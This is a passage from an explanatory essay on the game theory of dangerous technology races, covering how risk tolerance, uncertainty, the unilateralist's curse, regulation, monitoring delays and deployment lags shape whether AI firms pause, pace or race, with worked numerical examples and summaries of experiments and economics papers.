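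Barrett and Dannenberg point out that real negotiations resemble their game with an uncertain threshold, since countries have agreed on an ambitious limit and then pledged too little to meet it. This resemblance only weakly supports their explanation, because players in the version with no threshold also proposed more than they pledged and pledged more than they contributed, and only a third kept their pledges. Countries would behave in much the same way if they ignored tipping points and were simply reluctant to pay for a benefit that others would share.

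## What differing risk tolerances change

Every player in the chip game stood to lose the same €15 from the catastrophe. Governments and firms have different amounts at stake, and even when they agree on where a threshold lies, they may differ in how close to it they are willing to go. An actor's risk tolerance is the probability of catastrophe it accepts for a given gain. Outsiders can easily confuse this with how probable the actor thinks the catastrophe is, because either a high tolerance or a low estimate can lead it to race.

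### A catastrophe that falls on everyone

The running example has so far left out the damage from a catastrophe. Suppose every actor loses $k$ on average whenever anyone races.

| | The other holds back | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 4 | −k |
| **Race** | 3 − k | 2 − k |

If the other races, an actor loses $k$ whatever it does, so it still gives up 2 by holding back. If the other holds back, an actor that races now loses $1+k$ instead of 1. The required confidence becomes

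$$p^*=\frac{2}{3+k}.$$

With no loss from catastrophe ($k = 0$), an actor must be at least two-thirds confident that the other will hold back before doing so itself, as before. This threshold falls to one half when $k$ is 1, where racing stops being risk-dominant, and to one third when $k$ is 3. It is still 10% when $k$ is 17, and it never reaches zero, because an actor certain that its rival will race can't avoid the catastrophe by holding back and does better to race and at least keep up.

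That conclusion assumes that the racer's advantage survives the catastrophe. If the catastrophe would wipe out the advantage, an actor who holds back alone gives up less than 2, and gives up nothing if the catastrophe is certain.

### Three explanations for one decision

The catastrophe cost is the probability of a catastrophe multiplied by the size of the loss the actor assigns to it. Suppose Birch thinks a race has a 15% chance of ending in catastrophe and counts a catastrophe as a loss of 20. Its $k$ is then 3, so it needs to be one third sure of Alder. Alder needs to be one half sure of Birch, and at least three different facts about Alder could explain its higher threshold.

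| Laboratory | Chance of catastrophe | Loss if it happens | Payoff from racing alone, before $k$ | $p^*$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birch | 15% | 20 | 3 | 1/3 |
| Alder, if its estimate is lower | 5% | 20 | 3 | 1/2 |
| Alder, if its tolerance is higher | 15% | 6.7 | 3 | 1/2 |
| Alder, if its share of the gains is larger | 15% | 20 | 5 | 1/2 |

An actor that counts the catastrophe as a loss of 20 will accept a 5% chance of it in return for a gain of 1, while an actor that counts it as a loss of 6.7 will accept 15%. Alder might use the lower figure because it tolerates more risk or because it would suffer only a third of the harm. If each laboratory is 40% sure that the other will hold back, Birch holds back and Alder races, but an observer can't tell which reason explains Alder's choice.

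Actors could behave very differently because their risk estimates differ, even if their risk tolerances are the same. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) cites a survey of experts and forecasters about extreme risks from AI. The 75th percentile estimate was about 100 times the 25th percentile estimate.

Some kinds of evidence could separate the explanations:

- If Alder's estimate is the cause, a convincing test result that raises it to 15% will also lower Alder's required confidence to one third. If tolerance is the cause, Alder already accepts the 15%, and the result changes nothing.
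- Alder's share of the gains and losses should be visible in its contracts, ownership, insurance and legal liability.
- Tolerance is the hardest to observe. An outsider could look at the risks Alder takes where it has no rival and the odds are well known, such as the safety margins in its own buildings. This assumes that an actor treats unrelated risks alike.

Asking Alder for its estimate is less useful, because a laboratory that wants to race has a reason to call the danger small. Which policy would help depends on why an actor takes the risk. Better evidence can correct a mistaken estimate, and liability rules or an agreement to divide the profits can change an actor's share, but these measures do little about an actor that understands the danger and accepts it.

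### The fear of being exploited

A cautious actor that dislikes ordinary losses may prefer to race, because restraint is the bigger gamble. In the original game, restraint yields 4 or 0, while racing yields 3 or 2.

Economists describe such an actor with a utility function, which converts payoffs into how much the actor values them. If the actor values a payoff at its square root, going from 0 to 2 matters much more to it than going from 2 to 4. With no catastrophe cost, its required confidence is

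$$p^*=\frac{\sqrt2-\sqrt0}{(\sqrt2-\sqrt0)+(\sqrt4-\sqrt3)}\approx 0.84,$$

compared with two thirds for an actor that cares only about the average payoff. Caution about the catastrophe lowers the required confidence, and caution about being exploited raises it.

The same government can have both kinds of caution. Suppose it already owns 3 units, values its final total at the square root of that total, and loses a fixed 3 units whenever anyone races. To hold back, it needs to be 61% sure that the other will too, only a little less than the 72% it would need without the catastrophe. For an actor that cares only about averages, the same loss cuts the required certainty from 67% to 33%. The loss makes less difference to the government because its worst outcome, suffering the catastrophe and also falling behind, can happen only if it holds back.

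An agreement among states of this kind could therefore achieve a lot by compensating a state that keeps its word and is betrayed. Suppose this compensation raises the betrayed state's payoff from 0 to 1. With no catastrophe cost, the required confidence falls from 0.84 to 0.61 for the state that dislikes losses, and from 0.67 to 0.50 for the one that cares only about averages. The figures fall further, to 0.41 and 0.33, if the betrayer has to pay the compensation, but this requires someone who can force it to pay.

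### When the other side needs more confidence

Suppose Alder fears the catastrophe and needs to be at least one third sure that Birch will hold back before doing the same, while Birch fears exploitation and needs to be at least 84% sure of Alder. They adopt the earlier rule of holding back when they hear a regulator's broadcast, but each now has an independent 30% chance of missing it.

A laboratory that hears the announcement can be at most 70% sure that the other will hold back. That is enough for Alder but not for Birch, so Birch races. If Alder assumes that Birch is like itself, it holds back alone and gets the worst outcome in the game. If Alder knows how confident Birch needs to be, it can tell that the rule won't work and ask for a more reliable broadcast. The rule works for both only if each laboratory's chance of missing the announcement is at most 16%.

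Alder can also make the opposite mistake. If Birch needs only one-third confidence to hold back but Alder thinks it needs 84%, Alder expects Birch to race and races too, although both could have held back. Each laboratory therefore has to know something about the other's required confidence as well as its own. A rough figure is enough. Here, Alder only needs to know whether Birch's required confidence is above or below 70%.

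A difference in required confidence can even help if one laboratory can stop first, visibly and irreversibly. If Alder expects a race otherwise, it gains by stopping first as long as the chance that Birch will follow is at least $2/(4+k)$, or 29% when $k$ is 3. The actor that most fears the catastrophe needs the least confidence that the other will follow, so it is the better one to go first. Once Birch sees that Alder has stopped, it no longer has to fear exploitation, and it prefers the payoff of 4 from stopping to the 3 from continuing.

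Laboratory evidence also suggests that the other side's attitude to risk matters. In *Risk attitudes and the stag-hunt game*, Buyukboyaci (2014) told players about their opponents' risk attitudes. Players' willingness to try for the better joint outcome depended on their opponent's attitude but not on their own. By contrast, Girtz, Hill and Owens (2017) found that risk-averse people made the riskier choice less often in a series of games, and that responsibility for another player's earnings seemed to amplify people's attitudes to risk. If that result extends to politics, officials who decide for a whole country may be more affected by their own attitudes than students playing for themselves are.

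### Dangers that one actor can trigger

So far, one racer has been enough to make everyone lose $k$, but some dangers materialise only if many actors contribute. Suppose both laboratories must race before either loses $k$. The required confidence is then $(2-k)/(3-k)$, which is one half when $k$ is 1 and zero when $k$ is 2. When $k$ is above 2, a laboratory should hold back whatever it expects the other to do, because its own restraint is enough to prevent the catastrophe. In larger groups, one actor's restraint is seldom decisive, so each actor is again tempted to leave the work to others, the same temptation that made the players in the chip game fail.

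Whose tolerance matters also depends on how many actors it takes to cause the disaster. Suppose five laboratories agree that an experiment has an 8% chance of disaster, and the highest chances they would accept for the expected gain are 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 30%. Only the last two would run it. That is too few if the disaster can happen only when at least three laboratories run the experiment. But if one is enough, the most tolerant laboratory exposes the other four to the risk, and an agreement that leaves it out would not protect them.

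A group can make the same mistake even if none of its members is unusually tolerant of risk. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a hypothetical case in which 20 countries could each cool the planet by releasing aerosols. All of them want what is best for everyone. Nineteen decide that a release would do more harm than good, but one disagrees and releases the aerosols, which lowers the temperature for all of them.

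In their model, each of $N$ actors estimates the value of a project, makes a random error, and goes ahead if its estimate is above zero. The errors are independent and no more likely to be too high than too low. If the project's true value $V^*$ is negative, the probability that somebody goes ahead is

$$P=1-F(-V^*)^N,$$

where $F(x)$ is the probability that an error is below $x$. Suppose the true value is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. One actor then has a 16% chance of wrongly going ahead. The chance that at least one does so is 50% with four actors, 58% with five and 97% with 20.

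In this model, an actor that goes ahead while the rest hold back just has the highest estimate, though an observer might conclude that it is reckless. Real differences in risk tolerance raise the chance that somebody goes ahead. If the estimated value at which each of five actors will act also varies randomly around zero, with the same spread as their errors, that chance rises from 58% to about 75%. Shared errors lower it. If all five rely on the same report and make the same mistake, the chance is only 16%, the same as for a single actor.

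### How a group can avoid the curse

Bostrom and colleagues propose that actors who want the common good should make themselves less likely to act alone. They could start by pooling their information, but they may not know who else could act, and sometimes the information is dangerous to share. Even fully informed people often disagree. The mathematician Robert Aumann proved that rational people with the same prior can't disagree once their estimates are common knowledge, but real people rarely start with the same prior.

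Actors can also correct for the curse without talking. An actor's decision to go ahead matters only if nobody else does, so each actor should estimate the project's value on the assumption that everyone else has judged it harmful. If the values of projects vary around zero as widely as the errors do, each actor should require an estimate of at least 0.54 before going ahead when there are two actors, and at least 1 when there are four. The group can also leave the decision to one member or to a vote. The table applies the model to four actors.

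| Rule | Chance that a harmful project (−1) goes ahead | Chance that a beneficial project (+1) goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Each acts on its own estimate | 50% | 99.9% |
| One chosen member decides | 16% | 84% |
| Each acts only if its estimate is above 1 | 9% | 94% |
| At least three must agree | 1% | 88% |

In 1974, American microbiologists similarly agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss its safety. The moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975, which produced guidelines for resuming the work.

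If only actors capable of carrying out the project can vote, the result is biased towards optimists, because the vote leaves out everyone who judged the project a bad idea and never developed the means. Bostrom and colleagues also ask whether a country should have a vote if it intends to ignore the result. When a real vote is impossible, they suggest that each actor imagine one and follow the majority it predicts. To do this, an actor has to predict the others' opinions but doesn't have to agree with them.

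The reverse problem occurs when every member must agree before a group can act. If five states must all ratify a treaty that would benefit everyone, with a true value of +1, the chance that at least one wrongly refuses is also 58%. A treaty on a danger that one state can trigger has both problems, since a state that underestimates the danger can block the agreement and then cause the catastrophe. Letting the treaty take effect once most states ratify it keeps that state from blocking the agreement but not from causing the catastrophe.

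Bostrom and colleagues consider the objection that much progress has come from people who defied their peers. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most colleagues with the same access would presumably have voted against leaking them. Bostrom and colleagues reply that successes may be easier to remember than failures, and that earlier societies may have been so deferential that a bias towards acting alone did some good. This is reasonable, but it means that a group should correct for the unilateralist's curse only if it isn't already too timid, which may be hard for the group to judge.

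The remedies also assume that everyone wants the common good. A laboratory that expects to profit from going ahead has no reason to weigh its rivals' objections, and changing its decision would require an outside rule.

### Regulating a firm that accepts more risk

Koh and Sanguanmoo look for such a rule. In their model, a regulator and a firm begin with the same belief about whether a new technology is beneficial or harmful. The firm learns more as it develops the technology, but the regulator can't see what it learns. Given the same belief, the firm wants to develop the technology at least as far as the regulator does. They give three possible reasons: the regulator is more averse to risk, the firm doesn't bear all the harm, or the firm gets an outsized share of the benefit.

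These reasons can be impossible to tell apart. In the example payoffs, the benefit of a good technology grows steadily with development, and the harm of a bad one grows exponentially. The table shows how far each party would want development to go if it expected to learn nothing more. The regulator's risk aversion is set so that all three regulators agree at 90%.

| Party | 90% sure the technology is beneficial | 95% sure |
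|---|---|---|
| The firm | 2.2 | 2.9 |
| Regulator, if the public suffers twice the firm's harm | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| Regulator, if the public gets half the firm's benefit | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| Regulator, if it is more averse to risk | 1.5 | 1.9 |

In this example, the risk-averse regulator relaxes less after good news, which distinguishes risk aversion from the other two explanations. The response to good news doesn't show which of those two applies, an unequal share of the harm or an unequal share of the benefit.

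Koh and Sanguanmoo find that the rule that does best in the worst case, across everything the firm might learn, is a fixed fee for starting work, no further charge as development continues, and a hard limit on how far development can go. Because extra development incurs no extra charge, the firm stops early only if it has become pessimistic, and then the more cautious regulator wants it to stop too. The limit protects against a firm that stays just optimistic enough to continue when a regulator with the same information would stop. A tax that rises steadily with development doesn't protect against this, because the firm may get no bad news and remain barely willing to continue while the regulator's losses grow without bound.

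A rule of this kind still gives the best worst-case outcome when the regulator knows only the range the firm's payoffs fall in. The regulator therefore doesn't have to find out whether the firm is tolerant of risk, insulated from harm or likely to make a fortune. But the limit also stops a firm that has good evidence that the technology is safe. The regulator can move the limit if it learns something itself.

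This result weakens the case that actors need matching models, though the regulator and firm share a starting belief. The result also depends on a regulator that can enforce the limit. States could write a similar limit into a treaty, but each would still need enough confidence that the others would respect it.

### Risk and rivalry in a race experiment

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested whether people's tolerance for risk predicts how they race. They analysed the choices of 338 people recruited online, who played in pairs as rival technology companies. In each round, each player chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. After five rounds, the race had a 20% chance of ending each round. When it ended, the leader won 100 units, worth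 £2, or the players split the prize if they tied.

A winner that had chosen Unsafe risked a setback that would wipe out all its earnings from the race. The probability of a setback rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. Only the winner faced this risk, whereas the catastrophe cost $k$ is shared.

| Maximum risk | Unsafe choices, from the second round on | Average earnings if both always choose Unsafe | Average earnings if both always choose Safe |
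|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64.0% | 61 | 59 |
| 60% | 55.8% | 27 | 59 |
| 90% | 56.4% | 7 | 59 |

The last two columns, calculated from the rules, show how much worse mutual Unsafe play becomes as the risk rises, yet people changed their behaviour very little. Fernández Domingos and Han predicted less Unsafe play at 90% risk than at 60%, but found no difference. They added the 10% version later, with a different mix of nationalities. Unsafe play was more common at 10%, but the difference isn't statistically significant in their regressions, which adjust for nationality.

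The rules may explain part of this. In a nine-round race against someone who always chooses Safe, a single Unsafe choice wins the whole prize. Even when the maximum risk of a setback is 90%, that one choice carries only a 10% risk, and the player earns 99 units on average instead of 59. A little Unsafe play was therefore tempting in every version, so the results don't prove that people ignore danger.

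Before the race, each player chose one of six gambles, ranging from a guaranteed 28 units to a coin toss between 2 and 70. This measure of risk tolerance didn't predict Unsafe play. The rival's previous move was a better predictor. In one analysis, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just chosen it. But in the analysis Fernández Domingos and Han had planned in advance, which accounts for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, the link was weaker and narrowly missed statistical significance. The evidence that falling behind makes people choose Unsafe, which gives the paper its title, also depends on the analysis.

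If a person's choice of gamble doesn't predict how she races for money minutes later, an outsider should be wary of judging a laboratory's tolerance for catastrophe from the safety margins in its buildings.

Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the same game to language models. Over the first five rounds, the share of Unsafe choices ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, compared with 56% for people. The models also responded differently to changes in the maximum risk. Claude Opus 5 averaged 33%, but it chose Unsafe almost every time under the lowest maximum risk and almost never under the highest. GPT-5-nano's share stayed between 12% and 15% at all three levels.

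Pham and colleagues also told some models to act as executives with one of six attitudes to risk. Changing the instruction from the most cautious to the boldest raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50.5 to 98.3 percentage points, depending on the model. They regard the instruction as a command, not as evidence that a model has its own risk preference. It is unclear how well the models understood the game. A smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time in a separate test but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time.

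A company racing against such an agent may learn little from the agent's past choices, because the owner can change the agent's apparent risk tolerance with one sentence that the company never sees.

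## Trust and monitoring in a dangerous technology race

Most of the games discussed so far end after one choice or a few rounds. A technology race can last for years, so an actor can also respond when it learns that a rival has stopped. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies how such a race depends on how quickly firms learn what their rivals have done and how much they trust those rivals to respond sensibly. It opens with remarks that the heads of two AI companies made at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026. Two months after that paper, the same economists released a second model in which firms can slow down and speed up again. Both papers are preprints.

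### What the companies said

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said at Davos that he thought he would support a pause in AI development if every company and country joined in, according to Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help*. In another session, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said it was hard to get "an enforceable agreement where they slow down and we slow down". Fudenberg and Koh take these remarks to mean that each firm would slow down if its rivals did.

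Amodei was talking about a different rival. In the World Economic Forum's transcript, "they" are geopolitical adversaries who are building the same technology. He argued that if the United States stopped selling advanced chips to China, only the competition between him and Hassabis would remain, "which I'm very confident that we can work out". Fudenberg and Koh suggest that their model may also apply to the race between the United States and China. Like Transformer, Fudenberg and Koh also quote Amodei as saying that a slower pace "would be better for the world", but the transcript, which was produced by speech-recognition software, attributes those words to Hassabis.

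Transformer described the executives as trapped in a prisoner's dilemma. Hassabis said he would support a pause that everyone joined. If he meant it, their situation is closer to a stag hunt, in which each player does best by cooperating if the others do too.

The calls for a slowdown grew more specific over the year. The employees' petition for an international effort to pace AI development dates from July and had 1,386 signatures by mid-September, according to Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*. That month, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm has time to keep up. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* summarises his proposal:

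- Independent evaluators get the same access to a company's systems as its employees. Anthropic promised to do this whatever others did.
- AI companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with help from governments where necessary.
- Democratic and authoritarian governments coordinate with each other, which Amodei expected to be much harder.

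Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed that the industry should pace itself and promised to let evaluators in too. Elon Musk, who leads xAI, wrote "Dario is right". He later added that research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the whole plan. Governments were less receptive at first. President Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins", and the Chinese newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI, according to the newsletter writer Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

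Critics questioned Amodei's position as well as his plan. Karpf (2026) noted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and asked whether the industry should police itself at all. Amodei followed up in November with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which proposes principles for legislation. The blogger thezvi replied in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's own racing leads others to race.

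Firms give up nothing by making most of these statements and aren't bound by them, so a firm that intended to race might say the same things. The promise about evaluators is different because it could change what outsiders can find out.

### Where two fully informed firms stop

In *Racing to Ruin*, two identical firms improve their technology at a steady speed until each stops for good. While either firm is still developing, a disaster can strike and end both firms' profits forever. The hazard (the rate at which disaster strikes) depends only on how advanced the leading firm's technology is. Once both firms have stopped developing, using the technology carries no risk of disaster.

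In the paper's simplest version, a firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate $\alpha$, and its rival's progress lowers it at a rate $\beta$. If firm $i$ has spent $t_i$ years developing and its rival has spent $t_j$, its yearly profit is

$$\pi = e^{\alpha t_i-\beta t_j}.$$

Suppose a firm knows that its rival has stopped. Continuing for another moment raises all its later profits at the rate $\alpha$, but also puts them all at risk at the hazard rate $\lambda$. The firm therefore continues while $\lambda$ is below $\alpha$ and stops when they are equal. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, it stops when the hazard reaches 0.5 a year. Another year of development from that point would carry at least a 39% chance of disaster.

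Two active firms also stop at the point where a lone developer would, if each instantly sees what the other does and their rationality is common knowledge. Each knows that if it stops there, its rival will see this, find itself the only firm still developing, and stop too. Continuing would be even less attractive than it is against a stationary rival, because the other firm would also be advancing. The firms don't need a treaty or trust in each other's goodwill.

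Both firms would still have done better to stop earlier. When they advance together, each firm's profit grows at only $\alpha-\beta$, because the rival's progress cancels part of the gain from its own. With $\beta$ at 0.25, they would do best to stop together when the hazard reaches 0.25. But if one firm stopped there, its rival would continue to 0.5, so neither stops. If the hazard grows by a factor of $e^{0.4}$ each year (about 49%), it takes about 21 months to rise from 0.25 to 0.5, and the chance of a disaster in that time is 46%. Perfect monitoring and complete trust in each other's rationality prevent an endless race, but the firms still run this extra risk.

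### When news travels slowly

Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that a firm learns only after a random delay that its rival has stopped. They measure monitoring by the rate $\omega$ at which news arrives, so the average delay is $1/\omega$. The news is always true, but as in the electronic mail game, silence is ambiguous because the rival may already have stopped.

The worked example uses a constant hazard of 1, a discount rate $r$ of 0.1, and the same $\alpha$ of 0.5 and $\beta$ of 0.25. If the unit of time is a year, a year of racing carries a 63% chance of disaster. The hazard is already above $\alpha$, so each firm would prefer to stop immediately if the other also stopped. The table shows the value of each course of action to a firm, as a multiple of its current yearly profit.

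| Course of events | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Both race until disaster strikes | $1/(r+\lambda-\alpha+\beta)$ | 1.18 |
| The firm stops, but its rival never does | $1/(r+\lambda+\beta)$ | 0.74 |
| Both stop now | $1/r$ | 10 |

A firm that stops alone is worse off than one that races, because it faces the same disaster and loses its profits to its rival. Joint restraint is worth more than eight times as much as joint racing.

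If the rival is rational and stops as soon as it hears the news, stopping first is worth

$$V_S(\omega)=0.74+9.26\times\frac{\omega}{\omega+1.35}.$$

That comes to 4.68 with an average delay of one year, 2.19 with four years and 1.18 with 15 years. When the average delay is longer than 15 years, stopping first is worth less than racing. If each of two firms expects the other to race until it learns that its rival has stopped, both will then race forever, though there is another equilibrium in which they stop.

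The limit is fifteen years, even though the danger will probably strike within one year. It is that long because a joint stop is worth far more than racing, so even a small chance of the news arriving early makes the gamble worthwhile.

If the average delay is shorter than 15 years, every equilibrium in this example eventually stops the race. But each firm would rather stop second, because it can then keep improving its technology until it learns that the other has stopped. This gives both a reason to keep going. Fudenberg and Koh prove that, when news travels fast enough, the extra development is at most roughly proportional to the delay. With the example's numbers, that limit is an average of 15 days if news takes a day, and about five months if it takes a week. Five more months at this hazard would mean about a one in three chance of disaster. These are upper limits, and the firms may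 stop much sooner.

### Three zones of trust

So far, each firm has been certain that its rival is rational. Now suppose the rival may be a hostile type, which never stops. Let $p$ be the probability that the rival is rational. Fudenberg and Koh use the odds $p/(1-p)$, so odds of 1 mean a probability of 50%, and odds of 0.09 mean 8.3%.

Two rational firms can both stop on a known date, or one can stop first and hope the other follows. Both approaches fail, but for different reasons.

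A firm that expects its rival to stop on a known date can cheat by racing until it gets proof that the rival has stopped. With an average delay of four years, this is worth 4.12 against a rational rival, compared with 10 for stopping on time. Against a hostile rival, racing is worth 1.18 and stopping 0.74. The firm therefore gives up 5.88 by racing if the rival is rational, and 0.44 by stopping if it is hostile. These are the two regrets in the formula for required confidence, which gives

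$$p^*=\frac{0.44}{0.44+5.88}\approx 6.9\%.$$

A firm that stops first can't expect to get 10, because its rival keeps racing until it learns that the firm has stopped. With the same four-year delay, stopping first is worth 2.19 against a rational rival, only 1.01 more than racing. The firm risks losing 0.44 if the rival is hostile, so it needs to be about 30% confident that the rival is rational for stopping to be the better choice.

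These two figures divide the possible levels of trust into three zones.

| Confidence that the rival is rational | What happens with a four-year delay |
|---|---|
| Below 6.9% | In every equilibrium, both firms race until disaster strikes |
| 6.9% to 30% | Stopping together and racing forever are both equilibria |
| Above 30% | Racing forever becomes less likely as trust grows, and stopping together is still an equilibrium |

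In the lowest zone, two rational firms trust each other too little for either way of stopping to work, so they race to disaster even though each would have stopped if it had been sure of the other. This resembles the spread of fear among peaceful governments, except that here the fear can spread without any almost-hostile firms.

In the highest zone, the chance that two rational firms race forever is at most $(r/a)^2$, where $r$ is the odds needed for stopping first and $a$ is the actual odds. The 30% threshold corresponds to $r = 0.43$. At 50% confidence, the actual odds are 1, so the limit is $(0.43/1)^2$, or about 19%. At 80% confidence, the actual odds are 4 and the limit is just over 1%.

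### Why faster news can prevent a stop

In this model, better monitoring can do harm at some levels of trust. The next table gives the average value of each choice for two firms that are each 8.3% confident that the other is rational. The second and third columns apply if a rational rival is due to stop now. The fourth applies if it will stop only when it hears that the firm has stopped. Racing forever is worth 1.18.

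| Average delay | Stop together | Race until the rival's stop is confirmed | Stop first | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 1.51 | 1.42 | 0.86 | The firms can stop together |
| 2 years | 1.51 | 1.53 | 0.95 | The firms race forever |
| 1 year | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | The firms race forever |
| 6 months | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.20 | Stopping first becomes worthwhile |

With a delay of four years, a firm does better to stop on the agreed date, because waiting for proof would leave it in danger for too long. Faster news makes waiting safer. Once the news rate passes about 0.43, an average delay of 2.3 years, each firm prefers to wait and the joint stop fails. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when the news rate reaches about 1.79, an average delay of just under seven months, because at lower rates the rival would take too long to respond. Between those two rates, rational firms race to disaster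 because news arrives fast enough to make them wait for proof but too slowly to make stopping first worthwhile.

The firms are still at risk after crossing the second line. With a six-month delay, the formula allows up to a 90% chance that two rational firms race forever. Instant news lowers that limit only to 30%. With instant news, raising the firms' confidence in each other from 8.3% to 50% would lower it to about 0.2%. For firms that trust each other this little, more trust helps far more than faster monitoring.

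The low thresholds come from the payoffs Fudenberg and Koh chose. They require the discount rate to exceed $\alpha-\beta$, which is 0.25, but their example uses 0.1. The values above are still finite because of the hazard, but a low discount rate makes a lasting joint stop look especially valuable. With a discount rate of 0.3 and a delay of one year, a firm needs 25% confidence to stop together and 29% to stop first, compared with 12% and 11% in their example.

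The harm from faster news also depends on what the news is about. In this model, firms hear only that a rival has stopped, never that it is still racing, and a firm that has stopped can't start again if it finds out that it was alone. Fudenberg and Koh acknowledge that their limit on the race would no longer hold if firms could resume. The threat of resuming could persuade firms to stop earlier, but could also keep them racing longer.

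### Slowing down instead of stopping

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* lets firms change speed at any time, anywhere from a complete pause to full speed. It also adds a safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research or society's readiness. The threshold advances at a fixed fraction $g$ of the firms' top speed. Disaster can strike only when the leading firm's capability is above the threshold, and the hazard may grow as the gap widens. Firms that advance exactly in step with the threshold, which the paper calls pacing, face no risk.

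If the leader is already above the threshold, a pause doesn't remove the danger immediately. The danger lasts until safety catches up.

Whether firms pace or race depends on how the hazard compares with the profits they give up by slowing down. If both firms pace, each firm's profit grows more slowly than it would if both raced, by $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$. If only one slows down, its profit grows more slowly by $(1-g)\alpha$, because the rival keeps advancing. Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger as an effective hazard, the constant hazard that would make racing worth the same as it is under the actual, growing one. They first consider strategies that depend only on the two firms' current positions and the safety threshold, and find three cases:

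- If the effective hazard is below $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$, always racing is an equilibrium, and firms that start level with each other and with safety never pace permanently in equilibrium.
- If it is between $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$ and $(1-g)\alpha$, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- If it is above $(1-g)\alpha$, pacing is an equilibrium, but a plan in which both firms always race is not.

When the effective hazard is lowest, trust can't help, because both firms earn more by racing even after accounting for the possible disaster. They count only their own lost profits, so their choice doesn't show whether the public would accept the risk. In the middle range, the firms face something like a stag hunt, since both prefer the pacing equilibrium.

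The paper gives an example of the middle range, with $\alpha=2$, $\beta=1$, $r=3$ and safety advancing at half the firms' top speed. The effective hazard is 0.9, between the limits of 0.5 and 1. One firm has a small lead over the other and is exactly level with safety. If the leader slows to the speed of safety, the other firm catches up. If both then stay at that speed, the leader's total profit is worth about 0.370 times its initial rate of profit. If the other firm keeps racing and the leader has to speed up again, the leader gets 0.340. If the leader races from the start, it gets 0.345.

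The leader therefore loses about 0.005 if it slows down and the rival never does, and gains about 0.025 if the rival joins it. If the leader is sure the rival will do one or the other, slowing down is worthwhile as long as it sees at least a 17% chance that the rival will join. The leader loses little by testing the rival this way because it can speed up again, and because its own pause keeps both firms safe until the rival catches up.

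In this example's pacing equilibrium, the firm that is behind races until it catches up, so a leader that slows down gives up its lead. The criticism that a slowdown would suit whoever is ahead applies more to a pause that froze the current ranking. Critics also worry that government action would protect established firms from newcomers. Fudenberg and Koh note this concern, but their model has no newcomers.

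Pacing is easier to sustain when safety advances faster, the hazard is more severe, or firms are more patient. But faster safety progress doesn't guarantee pacing. If the hazard rises in proportion to the gap between capability and safety, racing is still an equilibrium for some dangers, even when safety advances almost as fast as firms can advance capability.

Fudenberg and Koh also examine strategies that depend on past conduct. In one, each firm paces as long as the other has always done so, and races forever after any departure. If the hazard never exceeds $(1-g)\alpha$, permanent pacing is possible exactly when it is worth at least as much to both firms as racing, and this plan achieves it. The threat of racing works only if each firm expects the other to carry it out and can see what the other is doing.

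### How long a firm can hide its progress

AI companies develop models internally before releasing them, so outsiders' knowledge of what a company can do is out of date. Fudenberg and Koh represent this delay with a fixed deployment lag $L$. A new capability brings in profit, creates risk and becomes visible to the rival only after that lag. A firm can therefore break an agreement to pace development and build a lead before the other firm finds out.

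With a constant hazard $\lambda$ whenever capability is ahead of safety, the value of cheating simplifies to

$$B(L)=\frac{1-e^{-aL}}{a}+e^{-aL}R,\qquad a=r-\alpha+\beta g+\lambda.$$

The first term is what the cheating firm earns while its rival is still pacing. The second term includes $R=1/(r-\alpha+\beta+\lambda)$, the value of a race between two evenly matched firms. The cheating firm enters that race with an advantage. In the middle range of hazards, pacing survives only if $B(L)$ is no greater than the value of pacing, $1/(r-g(\alpha-\beta))$. $L^*$ is the longest lag that satisfies this condition.

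Take the earlier values of $\alpha=0.5$ and $\beta=0.25$, a yearly discount rate of 0.3, and safety that advances at half the firms' top speed. Pacing is then worth 5.71. The formula gives these limits:

| Yearly hazard when capability is ahead of safety | Longest lag at which pacing survives |
|---|---|
| Below 0.125 | None |
| 0.13 | 3 months |
| 0.15 | 14 months |
| 0.20 | 4.5 years |
| 0.25 or more | Any lag |

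How long a lag is acceptable depends heavily on the hazard. A one-year lag is far too long if the hazard is 0.13 but acceptable if it is 0.15. Even when the lag is short enough, joint racing is still an equilibrium, so prompt information makes pacing possible but does not guarantee it.

Fudenberg and Koh infer that firms can gain by letting embedded evaluators, like those Amodei proposed, reveal the firms' internal progress before release. This works only if the information reaches the rival. An evaluator who reports incidents and checks safety practices, but keeps a company's capabilities confidential, wouldn't shorten the delay before the rival learns of the company's progress. Firms may be reluctant to reveal their capabilities, since that information could also help a competitor in other ways.

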